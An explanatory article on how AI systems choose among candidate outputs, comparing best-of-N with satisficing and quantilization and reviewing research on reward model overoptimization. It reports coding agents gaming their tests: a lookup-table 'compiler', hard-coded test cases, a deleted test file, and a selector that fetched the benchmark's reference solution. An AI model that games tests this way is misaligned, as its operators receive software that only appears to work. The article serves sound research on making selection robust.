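# Alternatives to picking the highest-scoring candidate: satisficing, quantilization and pessimistic scoring

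## Proposing, scoring and selecting

Many AI systems generate several candidates and use only one. A language model may write five versions of a piece of code, or the model that controls a robot arm may suggest 75 different movements. A scoring program rates each candidate, and the system uses the one with the highest score. This method is called best-of-N, where N is the number of candidates. It needs no retraining of the model, and it usually improves results. But the scores are estimates, so picking the highest favours candidates that were overrated by mistake as well as those that really are good, and these mistakes matter more as N grows. Researchers have therefore proposed other selection rules, which accept a somewhat lower score to reduce the effect of scoring errors.

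### From bug report to merged patch

The pipeline has a proposer, a scorer, a selector and often an actor. The proposer, usually a language model, generates candidates, which are possible answers, plans or actions. The scorer gives each candidate a number meant to track how good it is. The selector is the rule for picking one candidate after scoring, and the actor carries it out by running a command, changing a codebase or moving a robot arm. A chatbot may have no actor, because its user just reads the answer.

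Coding agents have all of these parts. *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) describes how OpenHands, an open-source agent, attempted SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problem reports from Python projects. Suppose a user reports that a payroll program crashes whenever an employee's record lacks an end date. The proposer, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, works through the report several times from scratch. The runs differ because its sampling is random, and each run produces a patch, a set of changes to the code.

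OpenHands then applies two scorers. The first discards patches that fail regression tests, which check that old features still work, or reproduction tests, which check that the reported bug is gone. The second, a reward model that the project calls a critic, gives each run a number. The selector submits the surviving patch with the highest number. On the benchmark, the process ends there. At a company, the actor would be a release script or a hurried engineer, and the patch would go into the live payroll system.

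The agent solved 60.6% of the benchmark with one attempt per problem and 66.4% with five attempts plus selection. Anthropic used much the same method for its 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4.5. It ran several attempts in parallel, discarded patches that broke the visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. The score on the same benchmark went from 77.2% to 82.0%.

### Where systems select among candidates

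It is now common to sample several answers from a model and keep one. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) calls it standard to sample many outputs in parallel and take either the majority answer or, where a verifier exists, the best one. Anthropic reported Claude 4 results on coding, science and mathematics benchmarks in which an internal model chose the best of several samples, according to fine print reproduced in Interconnects' *Claude 4 and Anthropic's bet on code*. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* describes a related but looser method, in which the model generates many ideas at once and may revise or combine them before it answers.

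Agents also select in the middle of a task. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one language model propose four or eight actions at every turn and a more capable model read the whole list and pick one to execute. The second model did both the scoring and the selecting, without a separate numeric score. Success on long terminal tasks rose by 5–10%. Other systems choose among whole agents. The search in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) uses a numeric grade to decide which redesigned agents to keep.

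In a third, less visible use, developers select among model outputs to make training data for the next model. For *Marathoner* (2026), the language model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks under three agent programs, and the developers trained a smaller model on only the 40,820 runs that passed every unit test. *RubricHub* (2026) scores responses against a list of criteria, drops those below a threshold and keeps the top one. According to the survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), verifiers trained to choose patches can also supply the rewards in reinforcement learning. An error in a scorer can then affect what the next proposer learns to write, including candidates that the scorer wrongly rates highly.

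### What the score leaves out

True value is how good a candidate is by the standard the designers care about. For the payroll patch, that would be whether everybody gets the right pay. The selector cannot see it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, build this into their formal model: the algorithm may draw as many responses *y* as it likes and look up an estimated reward r̂(*y*) for each, but it never observes the true reward r\*(*y*). They measure the scorer's quality by its expected squared error,

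ε² = E[(r̂(*y*) − r\*(*y*))²],

where the average runs over responses as the proposer normally generates them. A scorer can do well by this measure and still be badly wrong about some candidate that the proposer writes once in ten thousand tries, because so rare a candidate barely moves the average.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, attribute these scoring errors to the scarcity of good human-labelled data and the difficulty of turning aims such as helpfulness into a number. OpenHands trained its critic on unit test results, scoring a run 1 if its code passed every test and 0 otherwise. It also applied that score to the run's earlier steps, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. The critic therefore estimates whether the code will pass the tests, and the test results are themselves only an estimate of whether the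 software works.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far test scores can overstate how well a coding agent's software works. Each of its 30 large programming tasks had a visible test suite for the agents to work against and a hidden one. The visible tests check features one at a time, such as joining tables or grouping rows in a database. The hidden tests combine those features as a real user would and add no new requirements, so a program that meets the specification should pass both. The agents came close to full marks on the visible tests. On the hidden ones, the agent Claude Code scored roughly 43 to 48 percentage points lower, whichever search strategy the researchers used with it. In the most blatant case, an agent delivered a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of the test inputs.

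Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference a reward hacking gap, which uses the term broadly. Weaker models had larger gaps, and many of the failures were features that worked alone but failed when combined, which looks more like unfinished engineering than cheating. The distinction doesn't affect selection, because a lookup table and an unfinished attempt at a real database both get submitted if they pass the visible tests. A candidate exploits the scorer when it gets a high score through the scorer's errors rather than through true value, and it can do that by chance.

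A pipeline can also do harm when none of its parts is designed to. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated robot arm whose control model proposes short movements by imitating skilled manipulation. A verifier simulates each movement for five control steps and scores it half on safety and half on progress with the task, and a selector compares the scores. The study added errors only to the verifier's predictions, such as 10 centimetres of noise in the positions of objects, and left the control model and the robot's environment unchanged. The system then chose movements that the verifier predicted to be safe but that broke a safety constraint. Adding a filter that rejected every movement with a predicted violation did not stop this. With 75 candidates to choose from, 161 decisions still ended in an unsafe movement.

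Khattar and colleagues distinguish these cases from unsafe choices in which the verifier predicts the violation but the points for progress outweigh the penalty. This can happen even with a perfect simulator, because the fault lies in the weights the designers chose.

### The base distribution and the probability cap

The base distribution gives the probability that the proposer generates each candidate, before any selection. It matters because it describes how the system would behave without a selector, and for many proposers, people have already observed that behaviour and found it tolerable.

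Suppose the proposer only ever writes one of three patches for the payroll bug. Patch A stops the crash but underpays some people by a day. Patch B handles missing dates correctly. Patch C stops the crash by silently leaving the employee out of the payroll. All three pass the tests, which check only that the program finishes and that old cases still work. The critic scores C highest because it is short and tidy. The numbers below are invented. Best-of-10 picks A only if all ten draws are A, and picks C if C appears at least once, which has probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰.

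| Patch | Score | True value | Base probability | Probability under best-of-10 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pays some people a day short | 0.55 | 0.3 | 70% | 2.8% | 0.04 |
| B: correct | 0.80 | 1 | 29% | 87.6% | 3.0 |
| C: drops the employee | 0.85 | −5 | 1% | 9.6% | 9.6 |

The last column shows each candidate's probability after selection divided by its base probability. A selection rule's probability cap is the largest value this ratio can take for any candidate. For best-of-N the cap is at most N, because a candidate can be selected only if the proposer draws it, and the chance of drawing it at least once in N tries is at most N times its base probability. A rule that picked the highest-scoring candidate from everything the proposer could write would pick C every time, multiplying its probability by 100.

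A designer can also fix the cap in advance. With a cap of 4, patch C is selected at most 4% of the time, however high its score. The same fourfold limit applies to every harmful candidate, including those nobody has thought of. The expected harm is therefore at most four times what the proposer would cause with no selection, and the designer can rely on this bound without knowing which candidates are scored wrongly.

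However, the cap only limits a patch's chance of selection relative to how often the proposer writes it. If the proposer wrote patch C in 20% of its runs, a cap of 4 would allow it to be selected up to 80% of the time. The cap also limits rare good patches as much as rare bad ones. An excellent patch that the proposer writes once in a thousand runs can be selected at most four times in a thousand.

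Huang and colleagues instead use the same ratio to work out how many draws best-of-N needs to have a chance of matching a given good policy. Their "uniform coverage coefficient" is the largest factor by which that policy raises any response's probability above its base probability.

### Harm done and value lost

One measure for comparing selection rules is how often the selected candidate exploits the scorer and how much harm that does. In the payroll example, best-of-10 selects a candidate that exploits the scorer 9.6% of the time, compared with 1% without selection. If each exploit causes a harm of 5, the expected harm rises from 0.05 to 0.48.

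To measure this in real systems, a person or another model must check the selected candidates by better means than the scorer had. Bhandari and colleagues gave a judge model the tests, the reference solution and the full record of each run, and asked it to look for edited tests, copied answers and the like. It flagged 17 of 2,300 passing attempts. The rate was 0.9% without selection and 0.7% with it, so selection had not made the problem worse. *EvilGenie* (2025) also found low rates for three commercial coding agents on 145 clearly stated problems. The agents hard-coded the test cases in 0%, 0.7% and 2.1% of the problems, though one agent deleted the test file in 3.4%.

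These figures are good evidence that selection does not always lead to cheating. However, they count only flagrant shortcuts, so they would not include a program that passes the tests but fails in use. One of the 17 cases also shows how easily selection can lead to cheating. On an ambiguous task, the selecting model picked an action that tried to reach the benchmark's public code repository, reasoning that the expected answer was probably defined there. Over the next turns, it kept picking actions that led to the reference solution.

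The other measure is how much true value the rule loses compared with a perfect selector, one that sees true value and chooses from the same candidates. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) sets up this comparison for bug fixing. An agent writes 16 patches for each problem, and the evaluation reports how many problems the top-scored patch solves, how many a selector with access to the real tests would solve, and how many a random pick would solve. Huang and colleagues work with a more general version that they call regret,

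J(π\*) − J(π̂),

where J is expected true reward, π̂ is the system's actual behaviour and π\* is any better policy chosen for comparison, which need not draw from the same pool.

In the payroll example, a perfect selector with ten drafts would average 0.98, since it would take B whenever B appeared and otherwise nearly always take A. Best-of-10 averages 0.41, which is 0.57 lower. A single draft with no selection averages 0.45. Best-of-10 does worse than a single draft, even though it replaces many mediocre patches with correct ones, because one rare patch has a high score and a terrible effect.

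The robot experiments show both measures on real data. Khattar and colleagues report these results over all 60 test cases:

| | Episodes with a safety violation | Tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 10.3% | 43.8% |
| Best of 75, flawed verifier | 9.1% | 47.0% |
| Best of 75, perfect verifier | 4.5% | 49.8% |

On average, selecting with a flawed verifier still beat not selecting, but it delivered about half of the possible gain in safe completion and only about a fifth of the possible reduction in violations. A developer who tracked only completion would have missed most of the shortfall. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and judge a rule only by how little exploitation it adds. Picking at random adds none, but it also discards all the information in the scores.

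### Rules other than the maximum

The alternatives to best-of-N differ in what they do with the scores:

- Satisficing accepts a candidate whose score reaches a set threshold, without looking for the best.
- Quantilization ranks the base distribution by score and samples at random from its top fraction *q*.
- Weighting under a limit gives higher-scoring candidates a better chance, while restricting how far the resulting probabilities may move from the base distribution.
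- Lower-bound scoring subtracts a penalty from each score that grows with the uncertainty about it, and picks the highest result.
- Ensemble methods train several scorers separately and mark a candidate down when they disagree about it.

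## How picking the highest score fails as candidates multiply

In the payroll example, best-of-10 does slightly worse on average than a single draft, but smaller numbers of drafts do better. Average true value peaks at 0.60 with four drafts and then declines, even as the winning score keeps rising. With 100 drafts, patch C turns up at least once 63% of the time, and the average true value is −2.8.

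The effect of adding candidates depends on how large the scorer's errors can get and whether they fall mainly on bad candidates. The quality of the highest-scoring candidate can rise and then fall, keep rising however many candidates there are, stop rising, or fall from the start.

### The optimizer's curse

The mildest failure is that the winner turns out worse than its score suggested. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this for analysts who rank options by estimated value. Suppose three projects are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate is unbiased, with a random error of standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates still averages 0.85, because it is the one with the most favorable error. Smith and Winkler call the average gap between the winner's estimate and its true value, here 0.85, the expected disappointment.

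The gap is smaller when the projects' true values differ, since the best project then often has the highest estimate. But it shrinks slowly, as Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) showed after a reader found a mistake in their simulation. With true values one unit apart, the analyst picks the best project 73% of the time, but the chosen project's true value still falls short of its estimate by 0.54 on average. The original article had reported an average shortfall of 0.22.

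A disappointing winner may still be a good choice. Suppose that each candidate's true value and scoring error are independent of each other, that both follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, and that the score is their sum. Best-of-N then gives these averages:

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value with a perfect selector |
|---|---|---|---|
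| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

When the number of candidates rises from 10 to 1,000, the disappointment (the winner's score minus its true value) and the loss compared with a perfect selector both roughly double, from 1.09 to 2.29 and from 0.45 to 0.95. But the winner's true value also doubles, so a developer who can generate 1,000 candidates should do so.

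True value is half the score here because true value and error vary by the same amount, so a high score owes as much to one as to the other. In general, if V is true value, X is error, and both are normal with mean zero, then

E[V | score = s] = s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive this formula and point out that it implies true value would always rise with the score if independent normal error were the only problem. A noisier scorer would only slow the increase. If the errors had nine times the variance of the true values, each extra point of score would still add a tenth of a point of true value.

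Smith and Winkler propose using Bayesian methods to pull each estimate towards what the analyst would have expected beforehand, with a stronger pull on less reliable estimates. In the example above, this halves every score, which removes the disappointment but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the selector picks the same candidate. The adjustment changes the choice only if the scorer is more reliable about some candidates than others. Suppose one candidate scores 3 with an error variance of 3, and another scores 2 with an error variance of 0.25. Their adjusted scores are 0.75 and 1.6, so the second candidate wins.

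### Heavy-tailed errors

The reassuring result above depends on the normal distribution, which makes very large errors extremely rare. They are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution, where the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential. Formally, X is heavy-tailed if e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0. Financial returns are an example.

Suppose true values are still normal, but the errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavy tails. About one candidate in 130 then has an error above 5, while only about one in 3.5 million has a true value above 5. A very high score is therefore almost certainly due to error. Because errors are independent of true values, a candidate's huge error gives the selector no information about its true value.

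Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for a selector that accepts a random candidate among those scoring at least t. They assume that error and true value are independent, that true value has a finite mean, that the errors are heavy-tailed in a slightly stronger sense than the one above, and that the tail of true value is sufficiently lighter than the tail of the errors. Then

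E[V | X + V ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

When errors are heavy-tailed and the threshold is high enough, the accepted candidates are on average no better than a random draft. If the errors are instead independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of accepted candidates grows without bound as the threshold rises. Best-of-N follows the same pattern, because the winner among enough candidates will clear any threshold. With heavy-tailed errors, the winner's average true value first rises, while ordinary good candidates are still winning, and then falls back as candidates with rare, extreme errors start to win.

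Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The name slightly overstates their result, which is that the winner's true value falls to the average of the base distribution but not below it. The winner can do worse than a single draft, as in the payroll example, only if the scorer makes its largest errors on candidates that are worse than average.

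Independence therefore matters as much as the tails do. In a footnote, Kwa and colleagues describe a scorer that makes no errors at all on unusually good or bad candidates, but is erratic about mediocre ones, those with true values between −1 and 1. Its errors there are normal with variance 4, so they are light-tailed and average out to zero. Even so, nearly all the very high scores go to mediocre candidates, because it is far easier for one of them to gain 6 points by error than for any candidate to be worth 6. However high the threshold, average true value levels off. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It should be 1, since selection still favours the best of the mediocre candidates, but it is finite either way.)

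### How much best-of-N can amplify a rare candidate

All these failures involve rare candidates that win more often than they should. How much more often depends on N and is easy to calculate exactly. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, rank everything the proposer can write by score, assuming no ties. Let F be the probability that a single draw scores no higher than a given candidate, and G the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then F − G is the candidate's base probability, p.

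Best-of-N selects this candidate when all N draws score no higher than it, except when all N score strictly lower. The probability of that is

Fᴺ − Gᴺ = (F − G)(Fᴺ⁻¹ + Fᴺ⁻²G + … + Gᴺ⁻¹).

The first bracket equals p. The second is a sum of N terms, each at most 1, so the product is at most N·p. This matches the limit on best-of-N, which can make any output at most N times as likely.

A candidate comes close to the cap only if all N terms are near 1. This requires F and G both to be near 1, so the candidate must be rare and must outscore nearly everything else. Patch C meets both conditions, so best-of-10 amplifies it far more than the common patch B. Best-of-N therefore gives its greatest boost to the highest-scoring candidates, where the scorer has usually had the fewest examples to learn from.

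Researchers more often describe the effect of selection by its KL divergence from the base distribution. This is the average, over the candidates that the system actually selects, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection raised their probability:

KL = E[log(probability after selection / base probability)].

For best-of-N, the usual formula for the KL divergence from the base distribution is log N − (N − 1)/N, with natural logarithms. If u is the share of the base distribution that scores below a candidate, and the proposer hardly ever writes the same thing twice, best-of-N multiplies that candidate's probability by N·uᴺ⁻¹. The logarithm of this factor is log N + (N − 1) log u, and log u averages −1/N for the winner, which gives the formula. The divergence grows slowly, from 1.4 for 10 candidates to 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

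Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a proposer with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. As N grows, best-of-N comes close to always picking the better answer, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit. The gap is smaller for the payroll proposer, which has three patches. There, best-of-10 has a true divergence of 1.09, and the formula gives 1.40. The error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the proposer's most likely answer. The formula is therefore accurate for long free-form answers, where δ is tiny, but it can be far off for short answers or for a model that keeps repeating itself.

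A low KL divergence is also a weaker safeguard than a low cap on the factor by which any candidate's probability can be multiplied. The divergence is an average, so it can stay low even when that factor is extreme for a rare candidate. Kwa and colleagues prove that if scores under the base distribution are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Their construction raises the total probability of candidates scoring above a very high threshold t to c/t. This adds roughly c to the average score, while the divergence approaches zero as t grows. Best-of-N cannot do this for any fixed N, because it multiplies a candidate's probability by at most N and the construction requires a factor that grows without limit.

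### A bound on the loss

The cap also helps to explain how much true value best-of-N can lose. Huang and colleagues bound its regret against a better policy π\*, given the scorer's mean squared error ε² and true rewards between 0 and R. The bound also depends on a coverage coefficient C, which is the factor by which π\* raises a response's probability above its base probability, averaged over the responses that π\* gives. If π\* always submits the correct payroll patch, which the proposer writes 29% of the time, C is 1/0.29, or about 3.4. Their theorem states that

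J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≲ R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √(N · ε²),

provided N is at least some constant times C · log(R/ε). The sign ≲ means that the bound leaves out a constant factor.

The first term is the loss from drawing too few candidates, and it shrinks as N grows. If good responses are rare under the base distribution, C is large, and a small N may not produce any.

The second term is the loss from relying on the scorer, and it grows with N. The square root in this term follows from the cap. Best-of-N makes no candidate more than N times as likely as before, so the mean squared error on selected candidates is at most N times that on ordinary drafts, ε². The square root of this bound, √(N · ε²), limits how much the scorer overrates the selected candidate on average.

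If we ignore the constants and the logarithm and set R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, both terms equal 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 10,000, the first term falls to 0.001, but the second rises to 1. Since 1 is the whole range of possible rewards, the bound no longer guarantees anything.

Huang and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so the growth in the upper bound is not just the result of a loose proof. For any N, and any ε up to 1/4, there is a proposer, a scorer and a true reward for which best-of-N has regret of order √(N · ε²), up to logarithmic factors. For example, suppose ordinary answers are worth 0.5 and the scorer rates them correctly, but once in 2,500 drafts the proposer writes an answer worth 0 that scores just above 0.5. The mean squared error is 0.25/2,500, or 0.0001, so ε is only 0.01. Yet best-of-2,500 selects a worthless answer 63% of the time, and loses 0.32 on average.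 With the same ε but only 100 candidates, the corresponding bad answer turns up once in 100 drafts and is overrated by 0.1, so the average loss is 0.06.

The lower bound describes the worst problem a system with N candidates could face. That problem is different for each N, so the bound does not predict that any particular system will keep getting worse as N grows. But a developer who knows only the scorer's average error can't rule out facing such a problem.

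Even with the best possible N, best-of-N's worst-case regret shrinks like ε^(2/3), while Huang and colleagues show that another selection rule can achieve a rate of ε with the same scorer. Best-of-N falls short because it needs a large N to find good candidates, but its only protection against bad ones is a small N. It does reach the faster rate, up to a logarithm, if π\* raises no response's probability by a very large factor. Huang and colleagues expect this to hold for tasks with simple right or wrong answers, where the best policy spreads its probability over the correct ones.

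### Is the rise and fall inevitable?

Khalaf and colleagues' main theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", describes how expected true value can change as N grows. It covers any selection method controlled by a single parameter, such as N, that meets two conditions. First, raising the parameter must shift probability towards higher scores, so that for any two candidates the higher-scoring one becomes more likely relative to the other. Second, the rate at which a candidate's log-probability changes with the parameter must increase with its score. Best-of-N meets both conditions. The theorem states that, for any bounded true value, the expected true value either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once as the parameter increases.

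This allows four outcomes, which depend on how true value changes with score at the two ends of the ranking:

| Among the lowest scores, true value is | Among the highest scores, true value is | Predicted effect of more candidates |
|---|---|---|
| rising | rising | steady improvement |
| rising | falling | improvement, then decline ("reward hacking") |
| falling | rising | decline, then improvement ("reward grokking") |
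| falling | falling | steady decline |

So even under the theorem's assumptions, the rise and fall happens only if the scorer is broadly right about ordinary candidates and wrong about the top ones. In the normal example earlier in this section, there is no decline because a higher score always means a higher expected true value. In one of their experiments, Khalaf and colleagues create the decline themselves by making true value fall as the score rises among the top-scoring responses.

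The theorem is also too general as stated, as adding a fourth patch to the payroll example shows. Patch D is correct, outscores even patch C, and turns up once in 10,000 drafts, with C's share reduced to make room. Average true value rises to 0.60 at four drafts, then falls to −4.7 at about 460, when C is picked nearly every time. It recovers as D begins to appear, reaching 0.96 by 50,000 drafts. The curve turns twice, although true value is bounded and best-of-N meets both conditions. The gap in the proof is its use of a classical result on how often an integral can change sign. That result applies to a fixed function, but the function in the proof changes with N.

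A narrower version does hold for best-of-N. The curve changes direction no more often than true value does as score rises, so if true value rises and then falls, the curve has at most one peak. But the curve may fall from the first draft onward. If the proposer wrote patch A in 70% of drafts, B in 10% and C in 20%, the table would imply an improvement followed by a decline, but going from one draft to two would already lower the average from −0.69 to −1.50.

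If true value is guaranteed to have a single peak, a developer can find the best N by increasing N until true value starts to fall. Without that guarantee, true value may rise again after the first decline. In the example with patch D, however, few people would want to keep increasing N until true value recovered.

### What experiments have found

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement at OpenAI in 2022, using models from the GPT-3 family. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for true value. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller scorers, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, mostly on those labels. They then ran best-of-N with each small scorer and evaluated the winners with the large model.

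True value rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, it followed the curve

true value = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to each scorer. Gao and colleagues chose this form from data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it up to N = 60,000, where it still held. The peak comes at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. Because divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, the decline can take a great many candidates. A system that peaked at 19 candidates would lose all its gains at about 8,100.

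Larger scorers had a smaller β, so selecting with them led to a smaller decline. More training data also helped, though scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger proposer made little difference. The one with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than the one with 1.2 billion, but peaked at almost the same divergence.

Independent normal errors can't produce such a decline, so Gao and colleagues looked for another cause. They think selection mostly pushes candidates outside the range the scorer was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the scorer may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

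Later evidence from Kwa and colleagues fits this explanation. They checked two open reward models for heavy tails, another possible cause of the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. In the clearest test, a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. A separate search for token sequences with extreme scores found no scores large enough to matter. If the errors are light-tailed, the decline must come from a link between error and true value, with the scorer overrating a particular kind of bad answer. Kwa and colleagues add that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

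More recent experiments have used better scorers. Huang and colleagues had Phi-3-Mini, a small language model from Microsoft, answer questions from three benchmarks, and let four reward models each choose the best of 8,192 answers. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to a single answer:

| Scorer | GSM8K (school maths) | MMLU (maths and chemistry) | MATH (harder maths) |
|---|---|---|---|
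| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

With the weakest scorer, selecting from 8,192 school-maths answers was worse than taking the first one. Its loss on MMLU was about as large as the margin of error. The two strongest scorers still gave large gains at N = 8,192. They may have done better with fewer candidates, since these figures compare only N = 8,192 with N = 1, but any decline had not removed most of the benefit. Larger scorers were not always better, since the one with 3 billion parameters beat the one with 7 billion on two of the three benchmarks.

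Khalaf and colleagues repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with very small scorers of about 44 million parameters, some of them trained on data with a quarter of the labels wrong. They used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. For some scorers, true value again rose and then fell as the number of candidates grew. When a scorer's scores conflicted with true value throughout, it was best not to select at all.

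The most recent of these studies is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as true value, trained scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its judgements, and selected from up to 8,192 answers per prompt. Their question was how the height of the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons in the scorer's training data. They first prove, for a simplified model with normally distributed true values, that the gain is at most

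σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of true value, K is the KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses, and the expected maximum of n normal draws grows only like √(2 log n). Once K exceeds the term with M, the scorer has no more information to offer, and further selection cannot raise the limit.

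The measured peaks matched this pattern. For the smallest scorer, a curve in √(log M), where M is the number of training comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak between models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the results for that scorer barely separate the two, though the results for larger scorers fit the square root better. On either curve, the peak rises very slowly as comparisons are added. If the square-root curve continued to hold, raising the peak again by as much as it rose between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

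Aouad and colleagues therefore give a reason to expect that a better-trained scorer will still run out of useful information at some N. Their law describes the height of the peak but not how steeply true value falls after it. The other experiments suggest that the fall is gentler with stronger scorers, but none tested a scorer with more than 7 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards.

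## Accepting the first candidate that is good enough

The economist Herbert Simon proposed the idea of satisficing, or settling for a candidate that is good enough, to describe how people and firms actually decide. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he argued that nobody facing a complicated choice can work out the value of every option, so people look for a satisfactory one. A year later he introduced the word "satisfice", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice".

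In one of Simon's examples, a chess player who finds a forced checkmate usually plays it without looking for other winning moves. When Simon applied this approach to two middle-game positions, looking sixteen moves ahead, he had to examine fewer than 100 of the roughly 10²⁴ legal lines of play.

Simon's aim was to save effort. The player loses nothing by stopping at a checkmate, because the checkmate is real. With an imperfect scorer, a bad candidate can also pass the threshold. How well the threshold protects against this depends on how the system uses it.

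### Four rules called satisficing

Researchers use the word, or the idea, for at least four rules:

- First-to-pass looks at candidates one at a time and takes the first whose score reaches the threshold.
- Random-among-passing draws a fixed number of candidates and picks at random among those that reach the threshold.
- Constrained maximisation picks the highest value of one score, subject to thresholds on other scores.
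- Aspiration rules choose so that the expected result equals a set value, neither more nor less.

Suppose the proposer's draws are independent, and let s be the share of its candidates that pass. First-to-pass selects a passing candidate y on the k-th draw if the first k − 1 draws fail and the k-th is y. Adding up over all k gives

P(select y) = P(y) · [1 + (1 − s) + (1 − s)² + …] = P(y)/s,

where P(y) is the base probability of y. So the rule samples from the base distribution, restricted to the candidates that pass. It multiplies the probability of each of them by the same factor, 1/s, which is therefore its probability cap. Once a candidate has passed, a higher score gives it no further advantage. (If a designer sets the threshold so that exactly the top tenth of candidates pass, this is quantilization with q = 0.1.)

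In the payroll example, a threshold of 0.75 passes patch B, which is correct, and patch C, which drops an employee. Together they make up 30% of drafts. First-to-pass selects B 96.7% of the time and C 3.3% of the time, for an average true value of 0.80. Best-of-N never does better than 0.60 on the same patches. But 0.75 happens to be a very good threshold for this example. At 0.5, every patch passes and the average falls to 0.45, the same as with no selection. At 0.85, only C passes and the average is −5.

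The cap also gives a guarantee, by the same argument as for best-of-N but with 1/s in place of N. The scorer's mean squared error on accepted candidates is at most ε²/s. Every accepted candidate scores at least the threshold t, so

average true value of accepted candidates ≥ t − ε/√s.

With ε = 0.01 and one candidate in 100 passing, an accepted candidate is worth at least t − 0.1 on average, however many drafts the system is allowed. The bound for best-of-N gets worse as N grows. But s, the fraction of candidates that pass, depends on the task. On a hard task almost nothing passes, so 1/s is very large and the guarantee is weak. Limiting the system to N drafts helps, because the cap is then at most N, as it is for best-of-N.

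Whenever at least one candidate passes, picking at random among those that pass gives each candidate the same chance of being chosen as taking the first that passes. Iyengar (2026) proves this in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* by imagining that the candidates arrive in random order, so the first to pass is a random one of those that pass. In Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, stopping at the first pass achieved about the same success while using 5–25% less of the budget.

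Picking at random among the passing drafts loses its protection if the system removes duplicates first, as a programmer might naturally have it do. Out of 100 payroll drafts, 30 might pass, of which 29 are copies of patch B and one is patch C. A random pick among those 30 selects C one time in 30. After duplicates are removed, only one B and one C remain, so C is selected half the time. Since C appears in 63% of batches of 100, it is selected in about 32% of all batches.

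Choosing among passing candidates by score removes the protection. A system that draws N candidates and picks the highest-scoring one that passes is doing best-of-N, except that it submits nothing when none pass. In Simon's example of selling a house, the seller does the same when several offers arrive on one day, taking the highest offer above the acceptance price. This is sensible for a seller because an offer of $25,000 really is worth more than one of $16,000.

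### How many accepted candidates are wrong

When candidates are simply right or wrong, the effect of a threshold is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct, τ the chance that a correct one passes, and f the chance that a wrong one passes. Then

share of accepted candidates that are correct = τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose a test suite passes every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. If 10% of the candidate programs are correct, the formula gives 0.1/(0.1 + 0.045), so 69% of accepted programs are correct. On a harder task where only 1% are correct, the figure falls to 17%, so about five out of six accepted programs are wrong.

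The number of drafts does not appear in the formula. More drafts make it likelier that something passes, but they don't improve what passes:

| Share of candidates correct | Drafts allowed | Submits a correct one | Submits a wrong one | Submits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 10% | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| 10% | 10 | 55% | 25% | 21% |
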